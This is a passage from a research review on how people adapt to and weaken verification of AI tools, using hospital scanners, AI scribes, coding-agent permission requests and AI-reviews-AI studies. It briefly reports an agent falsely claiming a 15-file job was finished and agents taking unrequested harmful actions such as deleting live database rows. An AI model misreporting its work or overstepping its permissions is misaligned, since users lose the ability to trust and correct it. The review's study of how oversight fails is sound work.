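Tucker and Edmondson's data consists mostly of visible failures because they followed the work from the nurses' point of view, and nurses know when a drug is missing but are unaware of their own errors while making them. If nurses at well-regarded hospitals seldom reported even the failures they could see, deployers can't rely on staff reports to reveal an AI tool's silent failures.

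### When reliability changes, people pay more attention

A well-known experiment on flight automation found that people did not watch a bad tool more closely than a good one, as they should if long runs of success make them relax. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), 24 adults steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while software monitored four gauges. When a gauge went wrong, the software usually corrected it. When the software missed the fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the gauge and press a key.

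The software caught 14 of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block for some participants, only 9 for others, and alternated between these two levels from block to block for a third group. Participants in the alternating group were soon catching more than 80% of the faults that the software missed, while those with constant reliability caught far fewer. For participants with constant reliability, it made no significant difference whether the software missed two faults per block or seven.

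These results do not fit the simple model well. Participants whose software missed seven faults per block had good reason for a higher p, yet they did not monitor the gauges noticeably better. The results also complicate the claim that intermittent failure leads people to stop checking. Everyone's tool failed intermittently, and participants whose tool's reliability changed from block to block stayed alert. The researchers suggest that people form a fixed view of a tool early on if its performance stays the same, but not if it keeps changing.

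A later article, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), gives some support to the cost side of the model. It reports that after about 20 minutes, participants were substantially worse at detecting faults when reliability was constant than when it varied, but only if they had other tasks to do. When they only had to watch the gauges, they caught faults very efficiently in both conditions. Watching the gauges took attention away from the other tasks, which fits the finding that Dutch nurses with more patients worked around their scanners more often.

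An erratic AI assistant may not keep its users alert. The software in the experiment failed at least twice every ten minutes, so participants had many chances to notice a change. If an AI scribe's error rate rose from 1% to 3%, a physician would expect one or two bad drafts in the next 50 instead of none or one, and could easily miss the difference.

The experiments also suggest that some failures to check are unintentional. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a research review, concludes that complacency affects both experts and novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. A physician whose attention drifts while she reads a draft is making an error, not working around the procedure. A faster review screen may not help her much, though it could persuade a colleague who skips drafts to start reading them.

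### What false alarms do

Automation researchers call relying on a tool too much "misuse" and neglecting a useful tool "disuse". Frequent false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they often happen because an alarm's designers did not allow for how rare the danger is.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 drugs is about to go to the wrong patient. An alarm catches 99% of these cases and goes off by mistake in only 1% of the others. Over 1,000 drugs it will produce about one true alarm and ten false ones, so a nurse who hears it will find a real error only about 9% of the time. She has to check after each alarm, and she learns that the check is usually pointless. After enough false alarms she may mute the alarm or click through it, and then she will miss the true warnings too.

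In the London figures on scanner alerts, nurses changed what they were doing after 82% of alerts about the wrong patient's wristband, but after only 26% of other alerts. This is consistent with nurses responding to how believable an alert is. The other alerts may have been wrong more often, so the figures can't show how many true warnings nurses dismissed.

AI assistants can create the same problem by asking for confirmation too often. A coding agent's permission requests are useful for dangerous actions, but requests for harmless ones resemble false alarms. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which users who repeatedly approve requests stop paying close attention to them. Adding more requests could therefore make each one less effective.

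### Where the scanner is a good guide to AI, and where it is not

Staff face similar pressures with scanners and AI tools. The person who does the check spends time on it, other people bear much of the loss if it is skipped, and colleagues admire those who keep the work moving. The hospital evidence should also apply fairly well to visible failures of AI tools, such as a lost connection or a permission request that blocks a routine command. Staff will probably respond to these failures with bypasses and quick local fixes that managers seldom hear about.

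The analogy is weaker for silent failures because a person has to check an AI draft themselves. A scanner's software does the comparison and gives a yes or no answer, so the nurse only has to scan the right object. Mitchell and colleagues point out that long texts and computer code often have no single correct answer to check against, and that users may take a fluent style or citations as a sign of accuracy. A draft can also be wrong in an unlimited number of ways, so even a careful reviewer cannot have a complete list of things to check.

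This changes both d and c. Properly scanning a wristband takes seconds and should nearly always reveal the wrong patient, while reviewing a draft takes longer and catches an uncertain share of the errors. The effort of checking also varies with the task. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a paper on AI in regulated firms, argues that checking takes much less effort than doing the work when a tool copies fields from a document, but nearly as much as making the decision when the work depends on judgement. Staff who do judgement-heavy work therefore have more reason to skip the check, and if they do check, the deployer may save little.

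The worst failures may also be the hardest to spot. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users to rate descriptions of AI agent failures. The types that users rated most severe were also the ones they rated hardest to notice. In one case from an online forum, an agent reported that it had finished a 15-file job, but the user later discovered that it had not properly updated one of the files. The ratings are opinions, and surveys like this probably undercount silent failures because people can only report failures they noticed.

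AI tools also tend to improve faster than scanners, but this may not reduce the number of errors that get through. In Lijo's model, a worker who correctly weighs the effort of checking against the harm of missed errors checks less as the tool improves, so the share of drafts she passes on with an error stays the same until the tool is good enough that she stops checking altogether. Real operators will find it harder to judge how much to check, partly because the supplier can replace the language model behind a scribe overnight. A physician may then be relying on an estimate of p that she formed over hundreds of drafts from a different model.

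## How are clinicians and programmers already adapting to AI assistants?

As the hospital evidence would suggest, clinicians and programmers already avoid an AI tool when it makes extra work for them, and pass on its output with little checking when it looks right. Avoidance is fairly easy to measure because the computer system usually records whether someone used a draft. Poor checking is harder to measure because people can sign off on output without checking it carefully, so the most informative studies plant an error and count how many people catch it.

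### Replies to patients

*Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (Biro et al., 2025) describes a simulated exercise in which 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area each reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. One misspelled the name of a drug, another gave outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

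According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the faulty AI-drafted patient messages without any edits, and at least 65% missed each error. Physicians missed an average of 66.6% of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Only one physician corrected all four. Yet 90% said they trusted the drafts, and 75% thought them safe to use.

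These figures also show that physicians can edit a draft without catching its errors. At least 13 physicians missed each error, but at most 9 sent that draft unedited, so at least four edited each faulty draft and left the error in.

The study can't distinguish physicians who skipped the check, and so worked around the procedure, from those who read the draft carefully but missed the problem. The simulation could also have led physicians to miss more or fewer errors than they would with real patients. They had less reason to be careful because no one would suffer from a bad reply. But more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, which is probably a much higher rate of serious errors than physicians see in practice, and people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

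In ordinary work, many clinicians don't use AI-drafted replies to patients at all. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 healthcare professionals at a large New York health system through audit logs from October 2023 to August 2024, and found that they used only 19.4% of the drafts. Use rose from 12% to 20% after changes to the model's instructions, particularly among physicians, who preferred shorter drafts.

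The 19.4% is ambiguous because the system drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered. If the figure is a share of all drafts, clinicians used a draft for nearly every reply they sent. If it is a share of the messages they answered, they ignored about four drafts in five. The second reading fits better with the study's description of use as low, and with *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which found low use of drafts in real pilots and a near-universal need to edit them before sending.

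One reason to ignore a draft is that fixing it can take longer than starting again. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of 146,000 online conversations between patients and their primary care physicians. The researchers compared AI-generated replies with real ones and concluded that physicians may spend more time editing a draft than writing a reply themselves. In New York, however, drafts cut the time to answer a message by about 7%, although clinicians took slightly more steps.

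Ignoring a draft is a bypass, but where drafts are optional it breaks no rule, so it isn't strictly a workaround. It also does no obvious harm to oversight, because a physician who writes her own reply has at least thought about the question. The drafts that clinicians do use are more worrying. Clinicians in New York may have chosen the drafts that looked best at a glance, but the ketoacidosis draft would probably have looked fine at a glance too. Low use therefore limits how many errors can reach patients, but it doesn't show that clinicians are good at checking the drafts they use.

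### How many scribe notes do clinicians sign unchanged?

Researchers can compare an AI scribe's draft with the note the clinician signed. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) did this in a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, reported in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*. The 31 volunteer physicians produced 7,545 notes with the scribe, and the supplier could provide editing data on 960. Physicians signed 143 of these (14.9%) unchanged. In the median note, they changed 9% of the words.

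Some of the 14.9% of notes that physicians left untouched probably needed no change, so the figure doesn't mean that physicians failed to read one note in seven. The same physicians rated 356 drafts for errors and had no quality concerns about 68% of them. If they edited only to correct errors, they would have left far more notes untouched, so they evidently edit for other reasons too.

Some of the 143 notes that physicians left unedited may have contained dangerous errors. Physicians rated 5.3% of the drafts as containing an error that could cause serious harm if uncorrected. At that rate, about eight of the 143 would contain one, but the number would be close to zero if physicians read every draft and left only the good ones unedited. The editing data can't show which estimate is closer to the truth.

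There is also no agreed error rate to compare the editing with. *One note in three* (2026) tested three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations, using AI models to propose errors and then try to refute them. Between 28% and 97% of the notes contained a verified failure, depending on the standard applied. Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors, compared with 54% to 86% in other published audits, and the study attributes much of this kind of disagreement to differences in how researchers count. A manager who knows that clinicians left 15% of notes unedited would still need to know what counts as an error to judge whether that is too many.

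Clinicians also differ widely in how much they edit. At Davis, the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (Cho, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared 71,173 drafted note sections with their final versions at another University of California health system, in Irvine. It sorted 207 clinicians into three groups by how they edited: 175 edited moderately, 28 rewrote heavily, and 4 made essentially no changes to any section.

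The figure of four clinicians out of 207 offers limited reassurance because Cho and colleagues counted only everyday and clinical terms before and after editing. A clinician who corrected only a number could appear to have changed nothing, while one who deleted some chatty phrases and ignored a wrong dose would appear to be an editor. The researchers had also told their software to find three groups, so the result doesn't show that clinicians naturally fall into three types.

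### What clinicians change, and why

Much of the editing clinicians do on AI-drafted notes is cutting and adding sentences. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, studied 62,811 note sections from University of California clinics. Clinicians removed 216,199 sentences (about 3.4 per section), added 165,939 (2.6) and reworded 52,542 (0.8). The software counted a sentence as reworded only if it stayed fairly similar to the original, so a complete rewrite appears as one removal and one addition. Even so, the figures suggest that many clinicians use the draft as raw material for their own note.

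Zhou and colleagues focused mainly on hedging, or words such as "likely" or "possible" that express doubt. In the reworded text, clinicians added hedging to 4,803 sections that had none and removed all of it from 3,135. The most common swap was from "likely" to "possibly". The researchers interpret this as a shift towards greater uncertainty, which would make sense if scribes tend to sound too sure. But the reworded passages also grew about 43% longer on average, while the number of hedging terms rose by 49%, so longer text could explain most of the increase in hedging.

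Clinicians also correct many clinical facts. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight annotators examined 713 edited passages from 200 notes. Orders for tests and procedures featured in 40% of the passages, symptoms in 30%, medications in 27% and diagnoses in 26%. Changes of tone or certainty were much rarer. One clinician corrected the twice-daily dose of a seizure drug from "one pump" to 500 mg. This is good evidence that at least some clinicians read closely enough to catch a wrong dose. The study can't measure how often they miss one, because it included only notes that clinicians had edited and looked only at the changes.

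For *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the same research group asked 30 clinicians why they edited the AI's drafts. Some described serious errors. One AI scribe had recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's, and another had included a nurse's question about someone else's chemotherapy. Seventeen clinicians said they edited to keep the record accurate, while 25 mentioned standards of evidence, such as those for billing or legal protection. One clinician had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus", in case the patient turned out to have it.

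These reasons fit the simple model of checking, since a clinician may lose payment if the note lacks a billing detail, while a wrong dose mostly harms the patient. The counts are only weak support, because they show how many people raised a subject in an interview, and the interviewers had prompted them with examples of edits. The clinicians were also mostly frequent users of the scribe, so the study provides little evidence about those who had stopped using it.

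*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) tested a system that interviewed simulated patients and drafted notes and messages for a primary care physician to approve. The physicians accepted its messages, with or without edits, in 93.3% of cases. They often edited the notes, mainly to shorten them, but independent raters found no statistically significant improvement in the quality of care after the edits. Shorter notes may still help the next reader, but the edits are not good evidence that the physicians found clinical mistakes.

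### Does review take less time as clinicians get used to the scribe?

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians in simulations needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. The earlier illustration of when a physician would check a draft assumed two minutes. At 4.5 minutes, the same physician would no longer find it worth checking drafts with a 1% rate of serious errors. The paper also found that few studies measure the burden of editing. Review can be very effective, however. In notes made with speech recognition, it reduced clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%.

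In emergency departments, an AI scribe doesn't seem to have reduced the time clinicians spend editing notes. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) compared notes that the same clinicians wrote with and without the scribe at 14 departments of one American health system that introduced it. Median editing time was 19.2 minutes with the scribe and 18.4 without, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Clinicians typed 722 fewer characters per note with the scribe.

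Editing time is a poor measure of reading, so it doesn't establish that clinicians spent the saved typing time on review. The clock started when the clinician first typed or placed the cursor in the draft, and it excluded any period of more than 60 seconds without keyboard or mouse activity. A physician who read the draft for two minutes without touching the keyboard or mouse could therefore have been counted as idle. For notes written without the scribe, the clock also left out the time spent composing the first version.

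Clinicians' use of scribes can grow considerably. During the main study period, the typical user in these emergency departments used the scribe for about 16% of notes. About a year after full deployment, 202 of 414 clinicians were active users, and 77% of those used it for more than 40% of their notes. The paper at one point gives this as 77% of all clinicians, but the counts give about 38%. Either way, clinicians who kept using the scribe had many more drafts to review.

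It is not known whether they reviewed each one less carefully. *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice* reports that the average number of revisions fell from 1.36 to 1.26 among physicians who received AI writing help, and from 1.27 to 1.23 in a control group. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant. The researchers treat the fall as a sign that AI did not add to the burden of review. But physicians who had begun to trust the tool too much would also make fewer revisions, so even a large, statistically significant fall would have been ambiguous.

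### Choosing when to use the scribe, and speaking for its benefit

Clinicians can use an AI scribe for some notes and write others themselves. In the emergency departments, every clinician who used the scribe also wrote some notes without it. About a quarter of the recordings (4,379 of 17,780) never produced a note. Kashiouris and colleagues suggest that clinicians avoid the scribe when a conversation is interrupted or in several languages, when a patient can't speak, or when a short visit is quicker to type up. They had no data to test these explanations, but if they are right, clinicians have sensible reasons for avoiding the scribe.

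Others use the scribe for only part of a note. In Irvine, clinicians can insert up to four drafted sections, such as the patient's history or the plan, and Guo and colleagues found that some inserted only the sections they considered reliable. This could be a good way to use an unreliable tool if the clinician's view of which sections are reliable is correct and up to date.

Clinicians have also changed how they talk. If a patient points to a rash, the scribe has nothing to record, so one physician in Irvine says aloud that there is a rash on the patient's right arm. Others describe each step of an examination as they do it, or summarise the plan at the end of the visit. Nurses could do little like this with a barcode scanner. Speaking for the scribe seems mostly helpful to oversight, because it improves what goes into the tool and leaves the review in place. The supplier can also learn from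 it where the scribe fails. One drawback is that patients may hear more medical jargon than they can follow.

Cresswell, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, found similar behaviour in a National Health Service pilot in the English Midlands. They interviewed 45 people and observed 16 hours of consultations. Some clinicians worried that they were talking "like a parrot", and one general practitioner spoke as if a ghost in the room needed to know what the practitioner was doing. Opinions differed on whether this was a nuisance or good practice.

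A few clinicians in the pilot stopped using the scribe after technical problems. Many spent substantial time between consultations deleting trivial details and adding missing ones, such as drug doses, which offset the time the scribe was supposed to save. A scribe that was not connected to the patient record was easier to start using, but clinicians had to copy its text into the record by hand. Many in the region were already doing this informally with other tools, and some of this may have been unapproved AI use.

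### Rejected eye photographs in Thailand

Nurses were adapting to an AI tool's visible failures before language models reached the clinic. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) examines a Google system used at 11 clinics in Thailand. A nurse photographed the back of a patient's eye, and the software looked for damage caused by diabetes. To avoid mistakes, it rejected photographs below a quality threshold. In the first six months, it rejected 21% of 1,838 images, partly because many clinics had no properly darkened room.

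Under the original study procedure, a patient whose photograph the software rejected had to see an eye specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long journey and a day off work. Nurses retook photographs, hoping for a usable one. They were frustrated when they could see no sign of disease in an image that the software would not grade. Some bypassed the software by discouraging patients from taking part in the study, to spare them an unnecessary trip. This kept some patients away from a check that might have helped them.

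The quality threshold exposed failures that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. This protected patients from confident results based on bad photographs, but it also gave nurses more work and made patients travel more. The research team later changed the procedure so that specialists would review the rejected images before deciding on a referral. A scribe that marked doubtful passages, or returned no note when the sound was poor, would probably face the same problem. Clinicians would know more about where it failed, and some would use it less as a result.

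### What programmers do with permission requests

Programmers can stop a coding agent from checking with them at all. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). The article explains why Anthropic was replacing most permission requests in Claude Code, its coding agent, with an automated check by default.

Users approved 97% of the requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval before starting work. The same people can thus be much more critical at one kind of checkpoint than at another. Plans come up less often than commands, are written in ordinary language, and appear while the programmer is still thinking about what she wants. But she may also reject a plan because she prefers another approach, so the gap between 3% and 39% doesn't measure attention alone.

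Many users had also given the agent standing permissions, which approve a whole class of future actions in advance. Most of these concerned shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer's operating system and can do almost anything the user can do. The figures cover different groups and behaviours:

| Behaviour | Share |
|---|---|
| Users who had turned off permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
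| Interactive sessions that began with permission requests turned off | 25% |
| Active command-line users who had written a rule allowing some shell commands | 49.5% |
| Those whose rules allowed any shell command | 5% |
| Those whose rules were nearly as broad in practice | 43% |

The 43% had allowed any command that starts a programming language such as Python. A Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere, so this rule lets the agent do nearly anything without asking. A programmer may add it only because she is tired of approving the same test. She may not realise how much she has approved, because the rule sounds much narrower than allowing everything.

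As of June 2026, the share of command-line users with such written rules was growing by about one percentage point a week. It could not keep growing at that rate for more than about a year, and the new default probably changed the trend. The 62% includes people who clicked "don't ask again" only once as well as people who never see a request, so it is less alarming than it looks. The product offers these settings, so using them is a workaround only if the programmer's employer requires her to approve each action. Some standing permissions are reasonable, such as those for an agent working on disposable files in an isolated environment.

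### Why a 97% approval rate is weak evidence

Such a high approval rate could mean that many users click through without reading, as Anthropic suggests, but careful programmers would also approve most commands, because most are harmless. The rate alone doesn't show which explanation is right, because it depends on both how many requests are dangerous and how well people recognise the dangerous ones.

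Consider three invented programmers who each receive 1,000 permission requests and refuse 30 of them:

| Programmer | Dangerous requests | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Approval rate | Share of dangers stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads everything | 30 | 30 | 0 | 97% | 100% |
| Refuses at random | 30 | 1 | 29 | 97% | about 3% |
| Refuses only for convenience | 1 | 0 | 30 | 97% | 0% |

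All three have the same approval rate. Telling them apart requires knowing which requests were dangerous and what the programmer did with those. Researchers can get this information by planting a command they know is dangerous and seeing how the programmer responds. Approving it is a failure, however common dangerous commands usually are. Biro and colleagues gave physicians faulty drafts for the same purpose.

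### The planted command

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed.

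Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command. The margin of error is about two percentage points, so chance can't explain such a low figure. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. Testers stopped 6 commands that the check had allowed. These counts imply that 110 dangerous commands got past both.

Testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. One would expect this decline from approval fatigue, and it also fits the simple model, since each harmless request makes the next one seem less worth reading. But the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who worked fastest and read least from the beginning, which could explain some of the decline. The published figures don't separate this from a change within the same person.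 Fatigue from a long session also can't be the whole explanation, because about five in six testers approved the command even early in a session.

The catch rate for programmers at work probably differs from the 13.6% in the experiment. The testers were not working on their own projects and had no files to lose, so they had less reason to check. A programmer who knows her project might also recognise that a command would delete something important when a stranger would not. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, and the command was supposed to be easy to recognise. The rate at work could well be higher, but it would have to be several times higher before per-command approval looked dependable.

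Anthropic was also arguing for its own product. It chose what to test and what to publish, and its article announced that the automated check would become the default. This is a reason to want independent researchers to repeat the work, particularly the comparison between people and software. The 89% is hard to judge without knowing how often the check blocks harmless commands, since software that blocked everything would score 100%. The finding about the testers doesn't depend on how good the software is.

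Anthropic also examined sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. An AI model graded the harm in each session. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. Among those with the automated check, the figure was 2.4%. Studying real projects addresses one objection to the experiment, but users chose which mode to work in, and those who kept manual approval may have done so because their work was riskier.

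## Which adaptations are likely to defeat verification steps?

When a nurse scans a copied barcode or a physician signs a draft without reading it, the verification step still happens but loses most of its protection. The hospital studies and the early evidence from clinics and software teams suggest eight adaptations that could weaken checks of AI output in the same way. In the table's last column, "observed" means people have been seen using the adaptation with an AI tool or have reported doing so, and "inferred" means the prediction rests on analogy.

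| Adaptation | Hospital precedent | Expected AI counterpart | What brings it on | Evidence with AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted review | Giving a drug without scanning it | Signing a note or sending a reply unread | A long run of good drafts and a full schedule | Partly observed: physicians sent faulty drafts unedited, but may have read them |
| Reading the AI's summary instead of the source | Scanning a copy of the patient's barcode | Reading an agent's plan or summary instead of its code | More output than staff have time to read | Observed among programmers, inferred for clinicians |
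| Asking a second AI to confirm the first | A second nurse who already knows the first nurse's answer | Giving a task or draft to another AI and accepting the result if the two agree | Unfamiliar material, or too much output | Observed among programmers, inferred for clinicians |
| Signing first, reading later | Recording a drug as given before giving it | Signing a note to close the visit and planning to read it that evening | Other work has to wait for the signature | Inferred |
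| Approving in batches | Preparing several patients' drugs at once | Signing a day's notes in one go, or approving changes to many files with one click | A backlog, or an "approve all" button | Inferred |
| Standing permissions | No close precedent | Letting an agent run a whole class of commands without asking | Frequent requests that are nearly always harmless | Observed |
| Silencing warnings | Muting the scanner's alarms | Hiding or clicking through warnings about doubtful passages | Mostly false warnings | Inferred |
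| Second reviewer confirms without looking | A second nurse who signs as a formality | Approving AI-written code or notes because a colleague already has | The second reviewer sees the first approval and is busy | Inferred |

Standing permissions are among the best-documented adaptations to AI tools, but they have no close hospital precedent because a nurse can't approve next week's scans in advance. Someone who used only the hospital studies would have missed them, and the table may lack other adaptations that have no close hospital precedent.

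Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running commands or reading sensitive files, without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A manager who sees thorough code review therefore can't assume that the same developers read permission requests.

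### Checking something easier than the output

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the researchers' company. Some judged an agent's work by its plan, and some skimmed its explanation of its changes. One had the agent run tests they had agreed on and read the results, because this was easier than going through the code. Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident if the answers were similar.

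Some of these substitutes are much better than others. Tests that a person wrote beforehand can fail when the code is wrong. But if the agent misunderstood the task, the summary it wrote afterwards may well contain the same misunderstanding. Reading only the summary is then much like scanning a barcode on a doorjamb, where the match is real but doesn't involve the thing that needs checking.

A clinician could do the same by reading only the short plan at the end of a drafted note. She could check the plan against her memory of the consultation but would miss a wrong dose elsewhere in the note.

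### When the second reviewer already knows the answer

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a high-risk drug. In an independent check, the second nurse works from the original order without hearing the first nurse's conclusions. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, such as the name of the drug.

Westbrook and colleagues (2021) measured how often each happened at a children's hospital in Sydney. Observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients on nine wards and recorded how the nurses checked each dose. A reviewer who did not know the type of check then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

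Hospital policy required an independent double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses checked 36 of these (1.0%) independently and 3,296 (92.5%) with priming, meaning that the second nurse had already been told what to expect. The other 231 (6.5%) got an incomplete check or none. Vague instructions probably don't explain this, because the policy described the procedure in detail and included a flow chart. The second nurse spent an average of 6.4 minutes on each check, so most of them did look before signing.

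The required double-checks had no clear effect on errors. Nurses made about 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 without. These rates are high partly because the researchers counted departures from hospital medication rules and manufacturers' instructions as errors, as well as departures from the physician's order. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), so the study can't rule out a modest benefit. It also can't show whether independent checks work, because it included so few.

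Double-checks did seem to help when nurses chose to do them. Nurses double-checked 416 of the 1,577 doses that did not require a second check. The error rate for those 416 was 29 per 100 doses, compared with 37 for the rest (adjusted odds ratio 0.71, 0.54 to 0.95). Only seven of these checks were independent, so independence can't explain the difference. A nurse who asks for help because a dose looks odd may give her colleague something specific to examine. But the doses nurses chose to double-check may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

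Other studies of children's care found weak second checks. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* calls the checks its researchers observed "largely performative" and says nurses had too little time for them. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors could still have been corrected when the nurses double-checked, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of these cases, the nurses checked the incorrect step but missed the mistake.

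The wider evidence is hard to interpret because researchers often don't distinguish between independent and primed checks. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found 13 studies, of which only three reported whether and how they separated the two. It concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show that double-checking reduces errors. Another review, *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, recommends that the second nurse compare the prepared dose with the original order before seeing the first nurse's verification.

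A randomised simulation trial from March 2026 tested this kind of independence more directly. In the trial, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals checked drugs containing planted errors, both alone and in independent pairs. Nurses working alone caught 66% of the errors, and pairs caught 78%. Only experienced nurses benefited, improving from 63% to 83%. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 73% alone and 67% in pairs, not a significant change. They also did worse as the first checker in a pair than when checking alone, perhaps because they relied on their partner to find what they missed.

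### The arithmetic of dependent checks

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss only 4% of errors (0.2 × 0.2). If the second reviewer always follows the first, both miss the same 20%, and the second reviewer adds nothing.

Most pairs fall somewhere between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often both reviewers accept the same false claim:

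joint misses = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two reviewers' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If the misses are unrelated, ρ is 0. If the two rates are equal and both reviewers miss exactly the same errors, ρ is 1. If both miss rates are 20%, the formula reduces to 0.04 + 0.16ρ. The middle rows of the table use average correlations that Gorbett and his co-authors measured between AI models.

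| Pair of reviewers | ρ | Errors both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 4% |
| AI models from different families | 0.26 | about 8% |
| AI models from the same family | 0.36 | about 10% |
| The second follows the first | 1 | 20% |

The simulation trial suggests that even nurses told to work independently fall well short of the first row. A single nurse missed about 34% of the planted errors, so two fully independent nurses should both have missed about 11%. The pairs missed 22%, so the second nurse added only about half the expected benefit. Some errors were probably hard for everyone, and some nurses may have tried less hard in a pair.

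Two reviewers can catch fewer errors than one if each relaxes because the other is there. For example, if one careful reviewer would miss 20% of errors, but two relaxed reviewers each miss 50%, then 25% of errors will get past both, even if their misses are independent.

### When one AI checks another

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 12% of developers said they relied on another AI tool to review agent-written code. Choosing a reviewing model from a different company may do little to prevent shared mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families on judging whether claims were true. Using one method of reading judgements from the models' internal activity, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in different-family pairs. With a second method, the different-family pairs did slightly worse. Results for individual pairs ranged from 0.5%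 to 29%, so a deployer would learn more by testing the particular pair than by comparing the companies' names.

Better models may share more of their remaining errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The overlap was greater among more accurate models. Replacing both the tool and its AI reviewer with better models should reduce the total number of errors, but agreement between the two models on the remaining errors will be less informative than it appears.

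Adding more AI reviewers helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated that nine models from seven families gave about as much information as two independent votes. On one dataset, the nine models' unanimous answers were right 90.9% of the time, whereas unanimous answers from nine independent models of similar accuracy should have been right more than 99.9% of the time. The panel beat its best member on only one dataset, by a negligible margin. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 AI reviewers were worth about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel outperformed each of its members.

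Recent models still miss many errors when they review code. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Shen, Zhang and Wang had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 code changes, of which 55 were wrong but had passed the usual tests. The models accepted at least 45% of the wrong changes at every effort setting. This may overstate the problem, because the original task descriptions for 32 of the 55 may not have required the behaviour that the stricter tests checked.

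AI reviewers are worse at catching omissions from clinical notes than at catching added or altered facts. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave AI models a consultation transcript and a note, and measured how often they scored a flawed note below its correct version. Across eight reviewer setups, the rate was 79% to 94% for added or altered facts but only 50% to 63% for omissions, where chance would give 50%. Omissions are often an AI scribe's most common error, so a second AI may be least reliable at catching the errors the scribe makes most.

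Omissions leave no text in the note for a model to check. A model detects more of them if it first lists the facts in the transcript and then looks for each one in the note. Fox and colleagues tested two versions of this approach, which detected 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions. They also cite an earlier study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, so a person may catch omissions that a second AI misses.

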